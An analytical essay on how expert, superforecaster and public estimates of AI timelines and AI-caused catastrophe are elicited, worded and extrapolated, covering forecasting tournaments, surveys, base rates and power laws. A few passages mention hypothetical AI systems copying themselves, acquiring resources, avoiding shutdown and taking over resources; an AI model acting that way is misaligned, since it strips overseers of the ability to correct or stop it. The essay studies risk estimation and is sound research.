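FRI found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proven wrong. They also note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

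Confirmation-seeking would explain stubbornness equally well in sceptics and believers. There are also more ordinary explanations. In comments beneath FRI's announcement, participants describe waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes, and working with about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames. One spent 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Elsewhere, a participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and another saw someone give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that participants never properly considered many of the arguments.

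The composition of the groups matters too. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and have long worried about AI. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. Nobody knows what the median would have been among AI experts with no prior interest in existential risk, but it could well have been lower than 3%.

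The superforecasters' best argument for their lower figure is that participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. But the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom many had spent years discussing forecasts, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

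Low estimates may also have had an advantage in the scoring. Suppose two people assume that everyone else shares their estimate, which is 30% for one and 0.1% for the other, and the real median is 3%. If errors count in percentage points, the first is off by 27 points and the second by about 3, so the second scores better without knowing any more about AI or about other people.

### What the disagreement was about

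Some readers suspected that participants hadn't spent long enough on AI. In April and May 2023, FRI tested this with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Half were "concerned" experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The other half, the sceptics, were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, talked by video and summarised each other's arguments, and FRI judged the summaries to be good.

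Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4. Because FRI picked people with opposing views, neither median represents what experts or superforecasters generally believe. The definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse in which world output or population stayed extremely low for a million years.

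The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities mattered even less.

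Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of an informative question with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if the sign appears and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. Either way, she remains far below the concerned group. It may be unreasonable to hope for much more from any single question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* points out that if one near-term question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

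Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

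The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the death of half of humanity and a large fall in human wellbeing, so the figures aren't estimates of existential catastrophe. Still, they suggest that many sceptics expect serious trouble later rather than never. For the economist, a danger that arrives in 2450 may threaten as much future value as one that arrives in 2045, but research done today is much less likely to affect it. Such a sceptic could therefore agree that the long-run risk is large and still put a low value on the economist's work.

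These disagreements reflected different ideas about how to judge the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and no experiment due by 2030 is likely to show which one suits AI. Averaging the two groups' estimates would produce a number that neither group finds reasonable.

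A very informative crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. This makes it harder to treat the members of each group as independent sources of evidence. Being swayed by peers may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It may also be conformity, and the researchers couldn't separate the two.

### Asking the same people again

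The tournament stopped collecting forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys technical experts, non-technical experts and superforecasters. When the same people answer each time, a shift in the results is more likely to mean that they changed their minds than that different people replied.

In the panel's spring 2026 results, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by then that it existed. An expert with that view and a conditional median of 2050 would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half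 of 80%), so her overall median would be later. A modeller who enters 2050 as an unconditional median therefore makes the timeline too short.

The superforecasters no longer gave the later dates. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, they had given AGI a 13% chance by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, so some of the shift may come from the wording. The same people gave a 3.75% chance to "transformative AI", defined as AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year, but a 50% chance by 2060 to advanced AI under a third definition. If the groups now roughly agree about dates, different expectations about when AGI will arrive can't be the main reason they disagree about risk.

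When FRI first reported the panel's results, it mixed up two kinds of forecast that are easy to confuse. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario as the closest match, but then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected this in late 2025.

A panelist who answers 25% for rapid progress could mean either of two things. She may think there is a one-in-four chance of a future so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid". Or she may be certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expect a quarter of her colleagues to choose "rapid". She gives rapid progress a 25% chance only in the first case. One critic also pointed out that respondents had no way to say that none of the three scenarios fitted, a separate problem that the correction doesn't solve.

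Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's figures change. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second date is about 18 years earlier than the FRI experts' 2050. Some of that difference must come from the definitions, and some may come from who chooses to forecast on Metaculus.

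On extinction, the site's users are closer to the tournament's experts than to its superforecasters. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the users' mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Their agreement with the experts' 3% is weak confirmation, because they have no more to gain from a correct forecast of extinction than the tournament's participants had, and they have probably seen many of the same published estimates.

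### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud and false information to weapons and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own numbers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

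The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. These estimates look far more alarming than those from the tournament, in which superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%.

Most of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If losses are added up over five years, a risk that causes $10 billion in losses a year already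 reaches half the new threshold. An expert could sensibly give a $100 billion loss a 20% chance and extinction almost none.

The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall risk of catastrophe. If each were exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But a single disaster could belong to several categories, such as weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the researchers warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they didn't ask for the joint probability.

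The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves or were recruited through other participants, and each judged the risks in their own specialty. Of the people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. The Delphi method can clear up misunderstandings between experts but, like averaging, it doesn't remove a bias they share. The panel members didn't reach agreement on these questions, and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

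The study does provide some evidence on the economist's third parameter, the share of risk that work can remove. The experts answered again, this time assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their average estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and for AI systems pursuing unintended goals it fell by eight points to 9%. They apparently think that such efforts could remove nearly half of these risks. But each expert had to imagine her own package of measures, and the fall is the effect of a worldwide effort. None of these panels was asked to estimate what one more researcher would add to that effort, which is what the economist needs to know.

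## Experiments on how a question is worded and answered

Every estimate so far is a response to a question worded in a particular way, and most respondents had to answer with a percentage. Researchers can test how much this matters by randomly splitting respondents into groups and asking each group a slightly different version of the question. The random split makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. Psychologists call such a difference a framing effect.

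If a trivial change of wording moves the answers a long way, respondents probably had no settled number in mind and made one up on the spot. The size of the shift is then a rough measure of how loosely they held their opinion. By contrast, people asked for their age and people asked for their year of birth would give matching answers, because they already know the answer. But two wordings may differ in meaning, in which case it is reasonable for the answers to differ. Answers that don't shift can also be wrong, for instance because everyone remembers the same published estimate.

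### Asking for a date or for a probability

Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answer timing questions in years, and the other half answer in probabilities. Someone who thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can express that belief under either wording, so a difference in meaning can't explain a gap between the two groups' answers.

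In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who had supplied years, and after 34 years (2057) among people who had supplied probabilities. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups. People who supplied years also gave earlier forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The effect also appears when the question is about an ordinary job. Adamczewski reports that when respondents gave the chance that machines could replace a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. So the strangeness of HLMI can't be the whole cause. Perhaps people asked for a probability express doubt by giving a low number, while people asked for a date stay within the few decades they can easily imagine.

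The format of the question makes a moderate difference for the economist. The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and 30% within 20. Among those who supplied years, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, and a straight line between those points gives about 23% at 10 years. If her research takes 10 years to produce anything, switching from the first format to the second more than doubles the estimated chance that HLMI arrives before then, but she still has about a 77% chance of finishing first, down from 90%.

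The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 also appears with either wording. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the two groups' combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is much bigger. Respondents expect full automation, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, decades after HLMI. It should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates for the latest round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last column divides the wait for full automation by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

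| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has narrowed in years since 2022, but only because both dates have moved earlier. Proportionally, it has grown slightly. Between 2016 and 2022, answers to the two questions even moved in opposite directions, with the date for HLMI moving one year earlier and the date for full automation 28 years later.

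The survey team gave each person only one of the two questions, so this result could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation, far too many for chance to explain a gap of 69 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the survey team still finds the cause unclear after the latest round. They point out that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A respondent who fears a war or an economic collapse would therefore have a reason to give full automation a later date than HLMI.

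The raw answers suggest that fear of disruption can't explain much of the gap. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for full automation. If HLMI brings full automation with it, fear of disruption could explain the whole difference only if respondents thought disruption about 65% likely within 20 years. Using the medians, 30% and 2%, the figure rises to about 93%. Few AI researchers can think disruption that likely.

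The preceding questions offer a better explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. After that, they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs together. Respondents asked about HLMI got no such prompt, and may have imagined a highly capable machine without considering which tasks would take longest to automate. If this explanation is right, the earlier date, for HLMI, is more suspect because it reflects less thought.

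Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. A surgeon takes responsibility, reassures patients and decides which task to do next, and some people may not count all of that as "tasks". The phrase "full automation of labor" also suggests that people have actually lost their jobs. Under both definitions, respondents were supposed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but AI Impacts (2022) then asked in its questionnaire how likely it was that full automation "will happen", which respondents could easily take as a question about adoption.

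These explanations could all be partly true. A survey would show how much each difference contributes if it gave both groups the same instruction about disruption and put the list of jobs before the HLMI question for half the respondents.

Readers rarely learn that there are two dates. Of the 20 articles citing the 2023 survey that Adamczewski looked at, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This is part of his case for pooling the two sets of answers, since a single figure makes it harder for people to pick the date they like. He also points out that anyone who refuses to combine answers to different wordings should, to be consistent, refuse to combine answers given as years with those given as probabilities. But he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

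The economist has to decide which milestone the danger she is modeling depends on. If that milestone is a machine that can do AI research or run a cyberattack, she may need neither question's date. If she does need one, choosing the question with the later date roughly quadruples the wait and lowers the median chance of arrival within 20 years from 30% to 2%.

### Different descriptions of the catastrophe

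Estimates of the probability of catastrophe change much less. In 2023, AI Impacts asked its extinction question in three versions, and the median was 10% for the one limited to people's inability to control AI and 5% for the other two.

Chance alone could explain why the median was 10% for the narrower question, twice the median for the general one. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the narrower one, a difference that chance could produce with samples of 1,321 and 661. This difference was enough to double the median because the two shares lie on either side of one half. So the 10% may not reflect a reasoning error, although it looks like one because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could end human history.

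The 100-year limit in the third version lowered the share to 41%. The drop is probably real, and it is in the right direction, since a catastrophe within a century can't be more likely than one at any time. It is also small, which suggests that respondents place most of the danger in the next hundred years.

When asked to divide 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, 38% of respondents gave at least 10% to the worst. The mean for that outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question. One might have expected it to be higher, because the five-outcome question assumes HLMI is developed. Having to divide the total among five outcomes may have restrained people who would otherwise have given very high answers.

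The median and the mean each vary by no more than about a factor of two across these four questions. Grace takes this as evidence that the researchers' concern doesn't depend on a particular wording, and she is right about the wordings the team tried. But all four questions asked for percentages and used extinction to describe the worst case, so their agreement can't show how researchers would answer on another kind of scale.

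### Percentages or odds

In a survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage. When it asked for the chance as "1 in X", after showing examples of how likely other events are, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Both questions covered extinction from any cause, so the answers don't give a separate figure for AI.

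The examples included the chance that a tossed coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). So FRI had changed both the form of the answer and the information that came before it.

One interpretation is that people overstate small probabilities when they answer in percentages. They mostly see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where the numbers range from about 5% to 95%, and see odds in lotteries. Somebody who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might say "5%" when asked for a percentage and "one in a million" when asked for odds, and mean the same thing by both. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarks that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate of the risk while one in a thousand sounds like a high one, although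 they are equal.

On the other reading, the examples pull the answers down. The median of 1 in 15 million is slightly lower than the rarest example on the list, 1 in 10 million. That is what we would expect if people had no number of their own and simply decided that extinction was a bit less likely than anything on the list. If the rarest example had been 1 in 1,000, the median might have been thousands of times higher.

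Commenters proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the answer scale from that of the examples. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and answer in percentages. The other would see common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a number on a die and 1 in 100 for a fatal car accident, and answer in odds. If the first group still said 5%, most of the effect would come from the scale. If the first group gave tiny answers and the second didn't, most of it would come from the examples.

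Even that wouldn't show which answers are more accurate. Researchers could test this by asking in both forms about rare events with known frequencies that respondents are unlikely to have looked up. If one form gave more accurate answers about rare diseases and plane crashes, that would be some evidence that it is also better for extinction, though the evidence would be weaker for an event that has never happened.

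### Whether a researcher's 5% means 5%

The public's median on the percentage scale was 5%, the same as AI researchers gave in 2023. If changing the scale can turn an untrained person's 5% into 1 in 15 million, it might do the same to a researcher's. Grace replies to this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ.

She argues that a respondent who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is sound as an argument about rounding, but it would also apply to the public, whose median was still 5%. People may use 5% as a stock answer meaning "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

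Her argument from the spread of answers is stronger. Many researchers gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if someone who wrote 50% had meant a tiny probability. It would also be odd if many people sincerely believed the probability was above 10% while hardly anyone sincerely believed it was near 5%.

Even if every answer below 10% really stood for almost nothing, the mean would fall only slightly. In 2023, 53% of respondents to the general question gave such answers, so the true median would be close to zero. But those respondents are unlikely to have averaged more than 5%, so they contributed at most 2.7 points to the mean of 16.2%, and counting their answers as zero would still leave it at about 13.5%. In the latest round, 51% of respondents across the three versions gave at least 10%, so even the median would stay at 10%. The researchers' average would be far too high only if the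 scale had inflated the high answers too.

Grace also reasons that people who have thought hard about AI must have come across other rare events, and that if such comparisons had a lasting effect, these people should have lowered their estimates. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates of the risk. This is weaker evidence, because people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

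She added in October 2025 that she knew of only one study that had observed the odds effect, and that a replication would not show whether the low answers were more reliable.

Claims about how much the answer format affected superforecasters and tournament experts rest mainly on expectation. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity below the announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller for them than for the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers ten-thousandfold and the superforecasters' a thousandfold, both groups would still have been affected less than the public, but the experts' 3% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters'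 0.38% about 1 in 260,000.

Some participants in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million or less, so people practised in forecasting can give very small probabilities when they believe them. That makes it less likely that the superforecasters' 0.38% is just the smallest number that felt natural.

FRI hadn't given much thought to this effect when it designed the tournament, and the size of the effect surprised its staff. By the 2023 announcement, the institute had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. In late 2025, a staff member said FRI's standing expert panel would include tests of wording and answer format. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director tells Luisa Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the tournament's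 numbers could be too high or too low, and values them mainly as a stated starting point for people who disagree.

### How firmly each parameter is fixed

AI researchers' estimates of when HLMI will arrive, measured in years from the survey, differ by up to about a factor of two depending on whether the question asks for years or probabilities. They differ by up to a factor of four depending on whether it asks about "every task" or "every occupation". Both results come from large randomised samples and have recurred over several rounds, so the economist can treat these differences as a minimum for her uncertainty about dates. She should run her calculation with both the task and occupation milestones unless she can say why the danger she is modelling depends on only one of them.

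The same researchers' probability of catastrophe varies by no more than about a factor of two across four descriptions of the outcome when they answer in percentages. We can't tell from this whether their answers would be similar on a scale of odds. If switching to odds shifted their answers only a tenth as far as it shifted the public's, measured logarithmically, a median of 5% would fall to about 1.3%, and the value of the economist's work would fall by three quarters.

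Members of the public don't hold a fixed probability of human extinction, even to within several orders of magnitude. The percentages they give in polls are therefore very weak evidence of what they believe, and aren't a suitable input for the economist's model.

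## Estimates drawn from past events

A base rate starts from a count of past events, so the wording of a survey question can't affect it. A forecaster still has to use judgement to choose which past events resemble the one she cares about, decide what counts as a case, and adjust the resulting frequency for how the new event differs.

Forecasters asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro had to choose which past events to compare it with. No country had ever left. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who suggests treating the event as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. All three descriptions fit, and each could give a different frequency. This is called the reference class problem, because any event belongs to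 many classes and the facts about it don't settle which one to use.

Humanity has never gone extinct, and most people would say nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet, so the past frequency of both events is zero. A forecaster who thinks the probability of either is above zero needs a rule for estimating it from a record in which the event has never happened.

### Seventy years without AGI

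Davidson (2021) developed such a rule for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and was then told once a year how many researchers there were, how much computing power they used, and whether they had built AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

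The simplest estimate uses a rule devised by Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1 in n + 2, as if one success and one failure had occurred before the start. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt to build AGI gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

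Davidson keeps the imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If AGI had a 1 in 300 chance in its first year, the forecaster starts as though she had already seen one success in 300 years. Each real failure adds a year to that record, so after 70 failures the yearly chance is 1 in 370. The chance of failing in each of the next ten years is then

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

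because everything in between cancels. That leaves 10/379, or 2.6%, for success. In general, with first-year probability p and n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

| First-year probability | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% |
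| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |

Under Laplace's rule, seventy years of failure cut the estimated yearly chance of success from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72, but they hardly change an estimate that started at 1 in 1,000. A sceptic therefore can't justify a very low probability just by pointing out that researchers have been trying for decades. She would also have to argue that it was reasonable in 1956 to expect AGI to take many centuries.

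### Where the first-year probability comes from

The result depends most on p, which Davidson estimates using the reference classes. He considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, taking a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failed projects, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-year probability of about 1 in 300. A more optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years gives about 1 in 50.

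His other classes mostly serve as checks. He assumes that only two inventions have transformed work and society, and infers that p should be below 1 in 130. Scientists were also trying to build other transformative technologies in 2020. Giving all of them a high chance of success would imply an implausible number of revolutions per decade, so he sets a rough limit of 1 in 100. Finally, data on famous mathematical conjectures show that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year.

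The conjectures have the best data of the four, but Davidson thinks they are the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He calls all his arguments at this stage "fairly weak" and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. He would find it hard to defend anything above 1 in 50.

He also had to decide what counts as an attempt. With one attempt per calendar year, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. But a year when thousands of people work on AI seems to offer more chances of success than a year when a few dozen do. He therefore tried counting an attempt each time total AI research grew by 1%, which raised the estimate to 8% because AI research had been growing faster than research in general. Counting 1% increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system gave 15%, partly because he put half the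 weight on a late starting date in that version.

The starting date matters mainly when p is high. Somebody who thinks that serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, counts fewer failures. With p at 1 in 100 and each calendar year counted as an attempt, the later date raises the chance of success by 2036 from 9% to 12%. With p at 1 in 1,000, it makes almost no difference.

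Davidson averaged several versions of his method, gave less weight to those that had made early success likely, and set aside some probability for AGI being impossible. His final estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He chose the weights by intuition and expected others to get different answers from the same method.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, calls the model useless because research has no clear "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Research isn't a series of separate trials, like throws of a die, but Davidson replies that the model doesn't need it to be. A forecaster can start with a judgement about a long period, such as 25% within 100 years, and work back to p. If she then switches from yearly to monthly trials, p falls and the forecast stays almost the same. This answers the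 complaint about trials, but the forecast still depends on the initial judgement of 25%.

### What the prior leaves out

Davidson deliberately gave the person in isolation no knowledge of what AI systems can do. He wanted a starting point, or prior, that a forecaster could then revise using evidence about actual progress, and he warned that the method is less useful when such evidence is strong.

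In 2021 the missing evidence counted against a very early date, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. When Davidson assumed that nobody would build AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. If that assumption held, his method now gives roughly 4.6%. But some researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already exists, and his model has no way to represent a disputed success.

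The missing evidence now raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Suppose the economist thinks that today's AI systems would be 20 times as likely to exist if AGI were coming within ten years as they would be if it weren't. Multiplying the odds by 20 turns the 2.6% in the table into 35%, the 0.9% into 16% and the 7.8% into 63%. The starting probability still matters, but less than the factor of 20, which she can't get from any reference class. To estimate that factor, she would have to examine AI progress itself, as people try to do with trend-based timeline models.

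### Six classes for catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the danger from superhuman AGI, which to his knowledge nobody had done before. Five of his six classes give a figure for human extinction. He describes the work as rough and non-academic, and asks readers to treat the results as starting points.

| Reference class | Extinction within 50 years, arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
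|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All five, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% |

(Before taking geometric means he replaced zeros with the next smallest value, which is why one of them is higher than the arithmetic mean.)

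For the class with the most weight, newly capable species, the base rate depends on which cases are included and what is counted. About half of all species of megafauna, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out shortly after humans reached their part of the world. If humans are the only relevant case, the base rate is 50%. Counting genera, which are groups of related species, instead of species raises it to 67%.

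But Freitas-Groff points out that other intelligent animals have evolved without, as far as he knows, wiping out other animals. If the class is the eight living species of great ape, including humans, the average per species is an eighth of 50%, or about 6%. If it is the roughly 450 species of primate, the average is 0.1%. The number of extinct animals is the same in all three calculations, so the highest estimate is about 450 times the lowest because he changed which species count as cases.

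He then had to convert extinctions that took thousands of years into a risk over 50 years. For half of the weight, he assumed that AI would act at the pace of a biological species, so a human-like effect would take far longer than 50 years. For the other half, he measured time in computation. Using a forecast of computing power, he concluded that within 50 years AI systems would have done as much computing as human brains had done by the time the megafauna disappeared. Even this base rate therefore depends partly on a forecast. He combined these figures with others, including the effects of invasive mammals on island birds, to get the 6.7% and 0.5% in the table.

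No invention has caused human extinction, so an estimate based on past inventions depends almost entirely on the rule for handling zero counts. Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for ones that an observer might have feared would end humanity. His rule gives a probability of 1 in 2n + 2 after n harmless cases. Grouping the inventions into about nine categories gives 5%, while counting about 80 of them separately gives 0.6%. Laplace's rule would have given 9% for the nine categories. The count also suffers from selection bias, since anyone who makes such a list will find zero extinctions because nobody would be left to make it if an invention had killed everyone.

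The ends of Freitas-Groff's headline range, 0.03% and 4%, are the geometric and arithmetic means of the same figures, not lower and upper limits. Choosing between them changes the estimate by a factor of more than 100. The full range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of resources now available to humans that a superhuman AGI would control. His results ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He was surprised that they were so much higher than the figures for extinction. He thinks the overall existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two sets of numbers.

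These shares measure institutional power or automation, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities that people lose control. One class treats governments and companies as intelligences greater than any individual, and measures their power by, for example, government spending as a share of the American economy (44%) and the share of people who are citizens of some state (99.9%). Another uses forecasts of how much work machines will automate, so a world in which AI systems do half of all work under human direction would count as 50% AI control, though it might be a very good world. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that takeover in his sense could even improve humanity's prospects.

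He also seems to have made an arithmetic error. He gives an average of 30.5% for AI's share of the economy after 50 years, but the seven figures he lists for it are all above 50%. He uses this number in the averages for control but not in the extinction estimates.

### From small disasters to extinction

Analysts can also use records of hazards that have killed smaller numbers of people many times but have never killed everyone. They can plot how often events of each size occur and extend the line until it reaches the whole population.

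In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolates from past terrorist attacks, for which the data are unusually good. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that they followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending this power law to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorism will cause human extinction in the next 50 years.

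He advises readers not to take this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the line curved downwards very slightly, the answer could be a thousandth as large or less. The exponent that sets its slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

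One of Freitas-Groff's figures illustrates the problem. For his class of other extinction threats, he used a power law that researchers had fitted to biological terrorism, and got a chance of about 1 in 90,000 per year that an attack would kill eight billion people, or 0.056% over 50 years. This estimate is nearly 200,000 times higher than titotal's estimate for terrorism as a whole, which can't be right because bioterrorism is one kind of terrorism. At least one of the two extrapolations must be badly wrong for attacks that large, and we can't tell which from the small attacks.

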